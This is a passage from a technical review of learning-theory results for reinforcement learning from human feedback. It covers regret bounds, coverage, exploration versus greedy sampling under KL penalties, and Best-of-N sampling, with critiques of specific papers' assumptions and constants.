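With a linear reward, doubling the number of comparisons halves the squared error in any dimension $d$. The smooth case is much harder because a smooth function can behave differently in different regions. Splitting each coordinate in half gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ regions in ten dimensions, so a million comparisons average about a thousand per region. In 4,096 dimensions there are about $10^{1233}$ regions, almost all of which would contain no comparisons.

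A smoother reward would improve the exponent, which reaches 1/3 when $\beta=d$. But with $d=4{,}096$, the factor $d^\beta$ would then be $4{,}096^{4{,}096}$. Even for $d=10$ and $\beta=2$, the factor is 100, which raises the 0.14 in the table to 14.

The theorem's network is also very large. For $d=10$, $\beta=2$ and a million comparisons, its formulas give a width of about a million and a depth of about 290,000 layers.

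### Clear preferences and the number of responses

The condition behind $\alpha$ limits how often the best response wins only narrowly. For each alternative, the share of prompts on which the best response beats it with probability at most $1/2+t$ must be at most $c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, for some constant $c$. With $\alpha=1/2$ and $c=2$, for example, at most 10% of prompts can have a best response that beats a given alternative with probability 55% or less. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, narrow wins disappear and the outer exponent approaches 1. For $d=10$, the regret term is then 0.14 instead of 0.52.

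Language models don't satisfy this condition if one counts every possible response. "Cyril Ramaphosa" with a full stop is about as good as "Cyril Ramaphosa" without one, so on almost every prompt, another response is nearly as good as the best one. The condition is more plausible when the learner picks from a short list of clearly different answers.

A simple argument improves the regret bound without the condition. If the learner picks the wrong response, that response's fitted reward must be at least as high as the best response's, so the loss is at most the sum of the errors on the two. Averaged over prompts, regret is at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the squared error, so a square root replaces the cube root. Ignoring constants, the bound falls from 0.52 to 0.37. This rate is better than the theorem's whenever $\alpha$ is below 1/2.

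A larger obstacle is that Luo and colleagues assume a finite set of responses and, in the proof, give each response its own sub-network. Smoothness lets the learner generalise across prompts but not across responses. In that respect the theorem resembles the tabular case, where each response has a separate score.

The bound on the squared error therefore grows with the square root of the number of responses. It also contains a factor that is larger when the comparisons connect the responses less well. With ten responses, this factor is about 20 times larger if people compare only neighbours in a chain than if they compare all pairs equally often. If one response appears in only a single comparison, the factor grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, much as in the four-action example of Zhu and colleagues. With $10^{470}$ possible responses, the bound is too large to be useful.

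Luo and colleagues' experiments are also far from language. Their prompts were random points in ten dimensions, with two responses each and a reward built from sine functions. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, repeating each setting 50 times. Regret first fell as networks grew and then rose again, as the division into approximation and sampling error predicts. Many sizes in between did almost equally well, which is encouraging because nobody knows how smooth a real reward is.

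In another experiment, they replaced the choice probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose with the share of ambiguous pairs. Both results held for two other reward functions. These results support the view that network size and clear preferences matter, but the number of comparisons stayed fixed, so the experiments don't test how fast regret falls as $N$ grows.

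*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also analyses deep networks with Hölder-smooth rewards, but instead assumes that people rarely compare responses with very different rewards. This makes sense because the sigmoid is nearly flat at large reward gaps. The assumption can conflict with the earlier condition that the best response wins clearly, since a clear win requires a larger gap. Moderate gaps, of about 1, satisfy both.

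### Whether low intrinsic dimension rescues the rate

Responses may take thousands of numbers to describe but vary in only a few independent ways. If so, the number of independent ways, called the intrinsic dimension, might replace the much larger dimension in the exponent.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that contexts and actions together lie on a smooth low-dimensional surface, so data on one action is informative about similar actions, and that the reward has the form $f(\psi(x,y))$, where $\psi$ is an unknown smooth function that reduces the input to $k$ numbers. With smoothness $s$, the mean squared reward error is then of order $N^{-s/(s+k)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $s=2$ and a million comparisons, this rate is 0.1 with $k=10$ and 0.76 with $k=100$.

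This rate can't hold in general. The assumption allows $\psi$ to be the reward itself, with $k=1$ and $f$ the identity, so every smooth reward would qualify and the error would shrink as if the problem had one dimension. But the learner still has to learn $\psi$, and a smooth function on a ten-dimensional surface can behave differently in each of a thousand regions. The exponent should depend on the dimension of the surface unless $\psi$ is known or much easier to learn than the assumption implies.

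Even with that correction, the rate would be usable if the surface had about ten dimensions, but not if it had a hundred. The evidence that language is so simple is weak. Li, Ji and colleagues cite studies that found a low intrinsic dimension in pretrained language models, but those studies measured how few directions in the space of *weights* are enough for fine-tuning, not how many ways responses vary. They also infer a simple reward from the success of small preference datasets in practice, but that inference can't support a theorem meant to explain the same success.

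Their treatment of coverage is a more solid gain. The error for a target policy depends on

$$\sup_{f}\frac{\left(\mathbb E_{\text{target}}[f]\right)^2}{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[f^2]},$$

where $f$ ranges over functions that the networks can express or that are smooth. This ratio is never larger than the coverage coefficient. If the target policy writes "It's Cyril Ramaphosa" and the data contain only "It is Cyril Ramaphosa", the coverage coefficient is infinite. The restricted ratio can still be close to 1, because no function in the class treats the two very differently. It plays the same role as feature coverage in the linear theorem.

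But the theorem bounds the error in estimating the value of one given policy, not the regret of a policy that training has chosen for its high estimated value. It also requires each comparison to include a fixed third option with a known reward of zero, which ordinary preference data don't have.

### Wide networks as linear models

Another approach makes the network itself nearly linear. A network's output is a complicated function of its weights $\theta$, but for small changes from the random starting weights $\theta_0$,

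$$h(x;\theta)\approx g(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here $x$ describes a prompt and a response, $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and the network starts with an output of zero. The approximation is a linear reward whose known features are the entries of $g(x;\theta_0)$. In a very wide network, each weight has to change only slightly to fit the data, so the approximation can remain accurate throughout training.

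Inner products between these gradients form the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one response changes the score of another. For example, if training raises the score of "Cyril Ramaphosa", the kernel determines how much the score of "It is Cyril Ramaphosa" also rises.

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, apply this to online learning from comparisons. In each round the learner sees a context and $K$ actions, chooses two and observes which one a person prefers. Their algorithm picks the action with the highest predicted reward, then a second action whose predicted reward plus an uncertainty bonus is high. The bonus is large when the second action's gradient differs from the first's in a direction that earlier comparisons did not explore. Verma, Dai and colleagues suggest that developers of language models could use the method to decide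 which two of many generated responses to show people.

The number of features in this linear model equals the number of weights in the network. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019), an earlier analysis for numerical rewards, points out that a regret bound containing this number would be vacuous. Verma and colleagues use the effective dimension instead:

$$\tilde d=\log\det\left(I+\frac{\kappa}{\lambda}H'\right)=\sum_i\log\left(1+\frac{\kappa}{\lambda}\lambda_i\right).$$

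The matrix $H'$ contains the differences between the gradients of all pairs of actions in each round, and the $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. The number $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on moving the weights. Each direction in which the gradients hardly differ adds almost nothing to the effective dimension. If $\kappa\lambda_i/\lambda$ is 1,000 in three directions and 0.001 in a thousand others, it is about 22.

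The regret over $T$ rounds is then of order

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{\tilde d}}{\kappa}+B\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}}\right)\sqrt{T\tilde d},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ measures how hard the true reward is to express with the kernel. If $B$ stays bounded and $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, the average regret per round goes to zero. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of effective dimension when people's answers arrive late, and describes it as playing the role of $d$ in the linear setting.

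The theorem requires the network's width to grow at least as fast as $T^{14}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With all constants set to 1, a thousand rounds would require a width of more than $10^{42}$. The approximation also treats the gradients as fixed, so it does not cover networks whose features change substantially in training.

Verma and colleagues tested their algorithms using a network with two hidden layers of 50 units each and five actions per round, each described by five numbers. They recomputed the gradients during training instead of keeping the initial ones. With a squared and a cosine reward, their algorithms had lower regret than linear methods, whose regret kept growing at a constant rate. This is some evidence that the algorithms work outside the conditions of the proof. However, the experiments don't measure the size of the bound, and the linear methods were weak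 baselines because a linear model can't represent either reward.

### When the effective dimension grows

Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, object that the effective dimension can grow as fast as the number of rounds. They examine two earlier algorithms for numerical rewards. Both analyses assume that the kernel matrix, which has a row for every action in every round, has a smallest eigenvalue of at least some $\lambda_0>0$. If $\lambda_0$ stays fixed, each row adds at least $\log(1+\lambda_0/\lambda)$ to the log-determinant, which then grows in proportion to $T$.

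Verma and colleagues make the same eigenvalue assumption, so the objection also applies to learning from comparisons. Suppose each round adds one new direction with $\kappa\lambda_i/\lambda=0.01$. After a million rounds, $\tilde d$ is about 10,000 and $\tilde d\sqrt T$ is about 10 million. Their rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$, so the regret can't exceed 2 million and the bound is vacuous. It gets worse with every further round.

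Deb and colleagues describe this as linear regret, but they prove only that the bound on regret grows linearly or faster, so the algorithms could still have low regret. The eigenvalues may also shrink as similar prompts recur, and they acknowledge that the effective dimension grows only logarithmically if the eigenvalues fall quickly enough. The theorems don't establish whether this happens for real prompts and responses, which has to be tested empirically.

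Better algorithms can reduce the problem. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{\Gamma T}$ for a variant called SupNeuralUCB, where $\Gamma$ is a complexity term similar to the effective dimension. If $\Gamma$ is also 10,000 after a million rounds, the bound is about 100,000, or 5% of the largest possible regret. But if $\Gamma$ grows in proportion to $T$, the bound on average regret stays at 0.1 per round as $T$ increases.

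Deb and colleagues avoid the effective dimension by converting a guarantee for predicting rewards into one for choosing actions. Their regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their learner receives a numerical outcome for each choice instead of a comparison. The bound also grows with the number of actions, $K$, so it would be useful for picking from ten candidate responses but not for choosing among all possible texts.

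### Stability instead of counting

Algorithmic stability removes the need to count functions. A learning procedure is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes how well the resulting policy does on any prompt. A stable procedure can't have fitted the quirks of individual examples, so its performance on the training prompts is a good guide to its performance on new ones.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, apply this idea to the policy. They follow the policy through training in what they call an end-to-end analysis, whereas most proofs bound the error of the reward model and then assume that the policy maximises the penalised reward exactly. They prove that the policy's penalised regret is of order $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of training prompts and the exponent doesn't depend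 on $d$.

However, their analysis begins after reward learning. It assumes the true reward of every response is available, so $n$ counts prompts, not human comparisons. The only thing left to learn is how to respond well to prompts outside the training set.

The result depends on a feature-coverage condition. Let $V_S$ be the covariance matrix of response features under the trained policy, averaged over the training prompts. For every prompt and response, including new ones, the features must satisfy

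$$\phi(x,y)=V_S\,b+\rho,\qquad \|\rho\|\le\epsilon_n,$$

for some vector $b$ and a remainder $\rho$, with $\epsilon_n$ shrinking at least as fast as $1/n$. In other words, training must already have varied nearly every feature that will ever matter. Suppose one feature records whether a response rhymes, and no response to any training prompt does. The remainder for a rhyming poem then includes the whole rhyme feature, and it won't shrink until the training prompts include requests for poems.

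The result depends mostly on this condition. For a linear reward with weights $\theta^*$, the gradient of the training objective is $V_S(\theta^*-\theta)$. This gradient is zero at the optimum, so the error in the weights has no effect along any direction that $V_S$ covers. Only the remainder can contribute, so the learned and true rewards differ by at most a constant times $\epsilon_n$. For the exact optimum, this gives a regret of order $1/n$ or better without using stability.

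The published bound also depends on the dimension through its constant, which contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V_S$. The features have bounded length, so their total variance is bounded. If that variance is spread over $k$ directions, the smallest positive eigenvalue is at most of order $1/k$, and the bound is at least of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 4,096 directions, this is the same dependence on dimension as in the theorem of Zhu and colleagues. The bound is dimension-free only if the responses vary in a limited number of directions.

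The analysis of training steps is a clearer advance. After $T$ steps of gradient ascent on all the prompts, the regret is of order $T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$. For stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt per step, the regret is of order $T^{-1/8}+n^{-1/2}$. To make the first term as small as the second, the full method needs $n^2$ steps and the stochastic method needs $n^4$. With 100,000 prompts, that is $10^{10}$ or $10^{20}$ steps, far more than developers could run. Both guarantees apply to the step with the smallest full gradient, which isn't necessarily the last. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the regret fell as Li, Yi and colleagues added prompts and training steps.

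Their policies are also much simpler than a language model. Each one is the exact KL-regularised optimum for a reward linear in fixed features, and the true reward must be linear in the same features. Li, Yi and colleagues warn that applying the bounds where people's preferences are more complex could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

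## The view that ordinary online training already has low regret

The algorithm of Verma and colleagues adds an uncertainty bonus so that the learner tries unfamiliar responses. Language model developers mostly omit such bonuses and simply sample responses from the current model, collect comparisons and refit. On one view, this loop already has low regret, because a policy with a KL penalty stays random enough to keep gathering information.

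### Why bandit algorithms explore

Suppose an assistant can give two answers to a question. Users approve of one 50% of the time and the other 70% of the time. A greedy learner tries each answer once and then always gives the one with the higher average approval. With probability 15%, the first user approves of the worse answer and the second user rejects the better one. The better answer's average then stays at zero while the other's stays above zero, so the learner never tries the better answer again and loses 0.2 in expected approval in every later round. Its overall expected loss is therefore at least about 0.03 per round, however long it runs.

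The usual remedy is optimism. The learner gives each response the highest value consistent with the data, then picks the response with the highest such value. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains why this works: either the optimistic estimate is correct and the reward is high, or it is wrong and the learner gets information that corrects it. Another remedy is posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one plausible hypothesis at random and acts as if it were true (*Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, 2023). A response that people have rarely judged looks best under some plausible hypotheses, so the learner occasionally tries it.

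Both remedies require a lot of computation for language models. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) points out that computing a probability distribution over reward functions is intractable for nearly all reward models of this size. Exact optimism requires a search over every reward function consistent with the data, which is also intractable in general. If greedy learning were good enough, developers could skip both remedies.

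### How the KL penalty can replace exploration

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues analyse a loop with no bonus. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes one response to a new prompt, and the reference policy writes another.
2. A person chooses between them.
3. The learner refits the reward by maximum likelihood on all comparisons so far.
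4. The next policy is the exact KL-regularised optimum for the fitted reward.

"Greedy" here means that the learner uses the fitted reward as it is. The responses remain random, because the policy in step 4 is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that the loop can produce satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta}\;\le\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\; e^{1/\beta}.$$

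If the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 20% of the time and $\beta=1$, no later policy gives it less than 7% of the time. A few unlucky comparisons therefore can't remove it, whereas they could remove the better answer in the approval example. This bound on the ratio serves the same purpose as an exploration bonus.

The proof bounds the penalised regret, which subtracts the KL penalty from the value of both policies. Let $\hat\Delta$ and $\Delta^*$ be the learned and true reward gaps between two responses. The penalised regret in one round is at most

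$$\frac1\beta\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi',\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat\Delta-\Delta^*)^2\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is the optimal policy for some reward between the learned and the true one. The error appears squared because the penalised objective is flat at its maximum, so a policy slightly off the optimum loses very little. The ratio bound applies to $\pi'$ as well, so $\pi'$ gives any response at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times as often as the current policy does. The squared error on the responses of $\pi'$ is then at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times the squared error on the responses that people actually compare.

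That error shrinks roughly like $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, and the sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds is about $\log T$. The total penalised regret is at most

$$\frac{4\,e^{2/\beta+1}}{\beta}\;d_E\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and the Eluder dimension $d_E$ measures how often a learner that has fitted all earlier comparisons can still mispredict a new one. Without a KL penalty, each round's regret is typically proportional to the error itself, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, so total regret over $T$ rounds is about $\sqrt T$. After a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $\log T$ is about 14.

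This rate assumes realisability and an Eluder dimension $d_E$ that stays small. For a linear reward with $d$ features, $d_E$ is of order $d\log T$, which is small enough. For a neural network, $d_E$ could grow in proportion to $T$, as the effective dimension can, and the bound would then be vacuous.

Wu and colleagues also prove that greedy learning works offline, reaching a penalised regret of $\varepsilon$ with a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' four-action example, because the offline theorem requires the data to contain every response the reference policy gives, at a comparable frequency.

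A similar online result holds when people's preferences don't come from any reward, for instance because they are circular, but its constant factor is much larger. At $\beta=1$ it is about 130,000, compared with 80 under the Bradley-Terry model.

The experiments use linear rewards, five-dimensional prompts and six actions. With $\beta=1$, the greedy learner's regret grew about as fast as that of learners with two sizes of optimistic bonus, and ended slightly higher. The experiments also include the greedy learner with $\beta=1/2$ and $\beta=1/3$. These are strong penalties for rewards between 0 and 1, so the simulation doesn't test the conditions under which greedy learning should perform poorly.

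### What a weak penalty costs

The factor $e^{2/\beta}$ grows exponentially with the reward range (here 1) divided by the penalty strength $\beta$. The published theorem states $e^{1/\beta}$, but the proof gives $e^{2/\beta}$.

Its size depends on how far the developer wants to move the policy. If the reference policy gives the better of two answers with probability $p$, the true gap is 1, and the trained policy should give the better answer 90% of the time, then $e^{1/\beta}$ must equal $9(1-p)/p$.

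| Reference probability $p$ of the better answer | Required $\beta$ | Factor $e^{2/\beta}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.28 | 1,300 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 790,000 |
| One in a million | 0.06 | $8\times10^{13}$ |

The exponential is largely the coverage problem in another form. A policy that always gives the better answer has a coverage coefficient of $1/p$, and for small $p$ the factor in the table is about 81 times the square of that coefficient.

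Wu and colleagues write that they don't know whether this dependence is necessary. Xie and colleagues had already proved that some exponential dependence is necessary for a closely related loop, online direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on comparisons, treating $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. In the online version, the current policy writes both responses in each comparison. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a problem with two responses on which, with constant probability, every policy in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds has a penalised regret of at least 1/8. At $\beta=0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds.

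The reference policy in this problem gives the better response so rarely that people may never see it. The same reasoning applies to Wu and colleagues' loop. The ratio bound keeps the learner from abandoning a response that the reference policy gives regularly, but it can't help the learner discover one that the reference policy almost never gives.

Which policy writes the second response also matters. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 20% of the time, and the first informative comparison happens to favour Zuma. Maximum likelihood then puts the gap at its lowest allowed value, $-1$, and the Ramaphosa answer's share drops to about one in 90,000. If the current policy writes both responses, the next informative comparison takes about 44,000 rounds on average. If the reference policy writes the second one, as in the loop of Wu and colleagues, about one round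 in five is informative. Xie and colleagues also warn that when the penalty is weak, drawing both responses from the current policy can fail even if the reference policy has good coverage.

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), adds one term to the DPO loss. The term lowers the probability of the reference policy's typical responses, which leaves more for others. XPO's regret bound depends on coverability, which measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover every policy in the class. With two responses, coverability is at most 2, however rarely the reference policy gives one of them. The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, but it still grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The added term also makes the objective non-convex, and they expect it to become harder to optimise as $\beta$ shrinks.

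### Regret on the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that even logarithmic regret understates how fast greedy training learns. Some applications use the reward model only to choose the best response, so Kang measures the loss from that choice alone:

$$\mathbb E_x\big[r^*(x,y^*(x))-r^*(x,\hat y(x))\big].$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the response with the highest true reward, and $\hat y(x)$ is the one with the highest fitted reward. Kang calls this temperature-zero regret. Under the conditions below, its sum over online rounds stays below a constant, however many rounds there are. Offline, it shrinks like $e^{-cn}$ with $n$ comparisons, so reaching regret $\varepsilon$ takes a number of comparisons proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

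This doesn't conflict with the logarithmic bound because the two results measure different things. The table compares them for a true gap of 1, $\beta=1$, and a reference policy that gives the Ramaphosa answer 20% of the time.

| Learned gap | Share of Ramaphosa answers | Penalised regret | Temperature-zero regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.027 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 18% | 0.11 | 1 |

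Penalised regret is positive until the gap is exactly right, whereas temperature-zero regret is zero as soon as the gap has the right sign.

Neither measure includes the true reward that people lose while the system learns. If a company used the policy in the first row to collect comparisons from customers, it would keep losing about 0.6 of true reward per response, even with a perfectly learned reward.

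Kang assumes that the class of reward functions contains the true one and is compact, so its covering numbers are finite. The other main assumption is a uniform margin. For every function in the class and almost every prompt, one response's reward exceeds every other response's by at least a fixed $\Delta$.

In the proof, two functions less than $\Delta/2$ apart everywhere rank the same response first, so by compactness there are only finitely many rules for picking a response. Any function that picks wrong responses often enough to matter also predicts people's choices worse than the true reward does, by at least some $\gamma>0$ in expected log-likelihood. The probability that such a function still fits $n$ comparisons best is at most a constant times $e^{-cn}$. The sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite, which gives the constant bound. In the online case, the ratio bound again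 ensures that the policy keeps producing informative comparisons.

In most bandit problems, a margin gives only logarithmic regret, and bounded regret needs another source of exploration. Here the randomness of the KL-regularised policy provides that exploration, but it isn't always enough. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) considers models that learn shared features and separate weights for each user. It proves that if the users' weights don't span the feature directions that could change the best response, every learner in a broad class has at least logarithmic regret.

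Kang simulated the basic setting with six actions and five-dimensional prompts. Temperature-zero regret fell to almost zero within 100 online rounds for all three penalties tested, and cumulative regret levelled off. Offline, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than a $1/n$ curve did ($R^2$ of 0.875 versus 0.656 on a log scale).

To satisfy the margin condition, Kang searched for a problem in which the best action led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts, and rejected 46 random problems before finding one. So even with six actions, such a margin on every prompt is unusual.

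### Near-ties and unknown constants

The requirement that every function in the class has a margin rules out ordinary neural networks. Suppose one setting of a network's weights ranks the Ramaphosa answer first and another ranks the Zuma answer first. If the weights move gradually from the first setting to the second, the top-ranked response must change at some point, and there is a tie at that point. A class with continuously adjustable weights can therefore satisfy the condition only if all its members agree on the best response, which leaves nothing to learn. Kang acknowledges that the fitted class in the simulation violates the condition, because it includes a reward function that is zero for every action.

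This flaw looks repairable, because the argument seems to require a margin $\Delta$ only for the true reward. If a fitted reward is within $\Delta/2$ of the true reward everywhere, the response that maximizes the fitted reward also maximizes the true one.

Like the condition of Luo and colleagues, a margin for the true reward is implausible for free text because almost every answer has a near-identical alternative. Kang replies that people can barely distinguish responses with a tiny reward gap, and that the condition should apply to noticeably different candidates. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* adds that human annotators often disagree, so it is natural to treat imperceptible differences as no difference.

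The reply is reasonable from the users' point of view, because the second-best paraphrase serves them almost as well as the best one. But it isn't enough to fully defend the theorem, because there may be no clear boundary around the group of best answers. Adding one sentence to an answer may make no noticeable difference, while adding thirty does.

A more serious difficulty is the size of the constants. Compactness proves that $\gamma$ is positive but gives no way to calculate it. For pairwise comparisons with rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the offline rate is

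$$c=\frac{\gamma^2}{128\,(\log 2+2B)^2}.$$

Suppose $B=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$. This $\gamma$ is roughly the value for a function that gets every reward gap wrong by 0.3. Then $1/c$ is about 9 million, and the bound becomes informative only after several times that many comparisons. In online training, $\gamma$ shrinks by a further factor of $e^{4B/\beta}$, which raises $1/c$ to about 28 billion at $\beta=1$. The regret bound is constant in $T$, but it would be vacuous for any realistic number of rounds.

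Even $\gamma=0.01$ is optimistic. A language model gives every text some positive probability, so the top-ranked response is the highest-scoring of all texts. If a candidate reward function is wrong only about a text that the reference policy generates once in $10^{50}$ responses, comparisons will practically never include that text, and $\gamma$ is of the order of $10^{-50}$. Poor coverage therefore still affects the theorem through its constant.

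Kang also assumes, as do Wu and colleagues, that the learner finds the exact maximum-likelihood fit and the exact KL-regularised policy. Gradient training only approximates them.

### Exploration and greedy collection on language models

Wu and colleagues call for large-scale experiments that compare greedy sampling with other methods. Two earlier experiments on language models support deliberate exploration. In a preliminary test by Xie and colleagues, XPO performed as well as versions of DPO with passive or heuristic exploration and used significantly less preference data.

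Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, give a more detailed comparison. For each prompt, Google's small model Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses, and a selection rule picked two to compare. A simulated rater chose between them according to the Bradley-Terry model. The rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and fitted to human comparisons. The learner's own reward model was a small network on top of Gemini Nano's frozen features. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested four selection rules:

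- Passive sampling picks two candidates at random.
- Boltzmann sampling favours candidates with a high fitted reward. It worked best at low temperatures, where it is nearly greedy.
- Infomax trains ten reward networks and picks the pair on which their predictions differ most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one of the ten networks at random and takes its favourite candidate, then draws networks again until one favours a different candidate.

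Each learner's reward model picked the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the learner's score was how often the rater would prefer that pick to an ordinary response from Gemini Nano. This is close to Kang's criterion, since only the top-ranked response counts.

Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the level that passive sampling reached with 30,000. It also did much better than Boltzmann sampling, the best rule that didn't use uncertainty estimates. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses for comparison that were already clearly bad.

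Wu and colleagues analyse a loop that uses the fitted reward to choose responses, which passive sampling never does. Boltzmann sampling is a closer match. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tried separate temperatures for the two responses, but this brought no improvement, even though at one extreme it pairs the top-ranked candidate with a random one, much as Wu and colleagues do.

One prompt shows how a greedy learner can get stuck. The rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time, a reward gap of about 0.3. After 40,000 comparisons, double Thompson sampling ranked the two responses correctly, while Boltzmann sampling still ranked them in the wrong order. This is a single example, but its reward gap is slightly larger than the smallest one in Kang's simulation, where greedy learning needed fewer than 100 rounds.

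The experiment doesn't refute either theorem, because a logarithmic or constant bound with a large constant factor is compatible with a tenfold disadvantage. The learner's small model also probably couldn't represent the rater's rewards exactly, which violates realisability, though the same is likely with real people. And the learner kept only the latest 3,200 comparisons, while both theorems assume that it refits on all of them. This may have hurt the greedy rule most, because once its choices narrow, the older and more varied comparisons drop out of the data.

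## The view that guarantees hold relative to the reward model's error

The theorems so far all assume something about people's preferences or about how a model learns them, such as known features, smoothness or a low effective dimension. Some theorists instead treat the reward model as a black box with a given error and ask how much true reward a policy can lose because of that error. Their theorems apply to networks with any architecture and any number of weights, but can't be used to predict how large a network's error will be.

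### From the error on old responses to the error on new ones

Fix a prompt and let $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r^*(y)$ be the reward model's mistake on response $y$. The reward error on the reference policy's responses is $\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e(y)^2]$. The average mistake under another policy $\pi$ is a reweighted average over the same responses:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,e(y)\right].$$

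By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. So

$$\big|\mathbb E_{\pi}[e]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}=\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The last step holds because averaging the squared ratio under the reference policy is the same as averaging the ratio under $\pi$, which gives the coverage coefficient. This argument, called a change of measure, only requires that $\pi$ never produces a response that the reference policy can't produce.

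The inequality is nearly exact in the background section's example, where the reward model overrates a one-in-a-thousand odd response by 5. The reward error is 0.025, and the trained policy gives that response 75% of the time, so its coverage coefficient is about 563. The inequality bounds the average mistake by $\sqrt{563\times0.025}\approx3.75$, and the actual average is $0.75\times5=3.75$.

To get a regret bound, write $\hat J$ for the average learned reward. Splitting the regret into three parts, as in the pessimism proof of Zhu and colleagues, and applying the inequality to the first and last parts gives

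$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{C(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon^2}+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term is small if the data cover one good policy. The bracket is at most zero if $\hat\pi$ maximises the learned reward. But the last term can be very large, because maximising the learned reward can produce almost any policy, including one with a very large coverage coefficient. A good method therefore has to find responses with a high learned reward while limiting $C(\hat\pi)$.

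### A limit that applies to every method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this problem for methods that don't change the language model's weights. For each prompt, these methods sample responses from the reference policy and use the learned rewards to choose which one to return.

They first prove that some regret is unavoidable. For any method and any coverage level $C$ from 16 up to the largest the reference policy allows, there is a problem on which the regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$.

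For example, suppose the reward model gives every response the same score, but one sixteenth of the reference policy's responses are actually better by 0.04. The reward error is $0.04^2/16=0.0001$. A policy that gives only the better responses has a coverage coefficient of 16 and gains 0.04. But the scores don't distinguish the better responses from the rest, so no method can reliably find them.

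### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Developers use it widely because it needs no training. Huang and colleagues prove that, for large enough $N$, its regret is at most of order

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy.

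The second term follows from the change of measure. Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the $N$ draws, and the probability of that is at most $N$ times the response's probability under the reference policy. The coverage coefficient of Best-of-N is therefore at most $N$.

The first term is the loss from drawing too few responses. Some responses are more than $M$ times as likely under the comparison policy as under the policy that supplies the draws. By Markov's inequality, the comparison policy gives such responses at most $C/M$ of the time, so ignoring them adds at most $R_{\max}C/M$ to the loss. About $M\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$ draws are enough to imitate the rest of the comparison policy, and Best-of-N does at least as well on the learned reward as any other way of choosing from the same draws.

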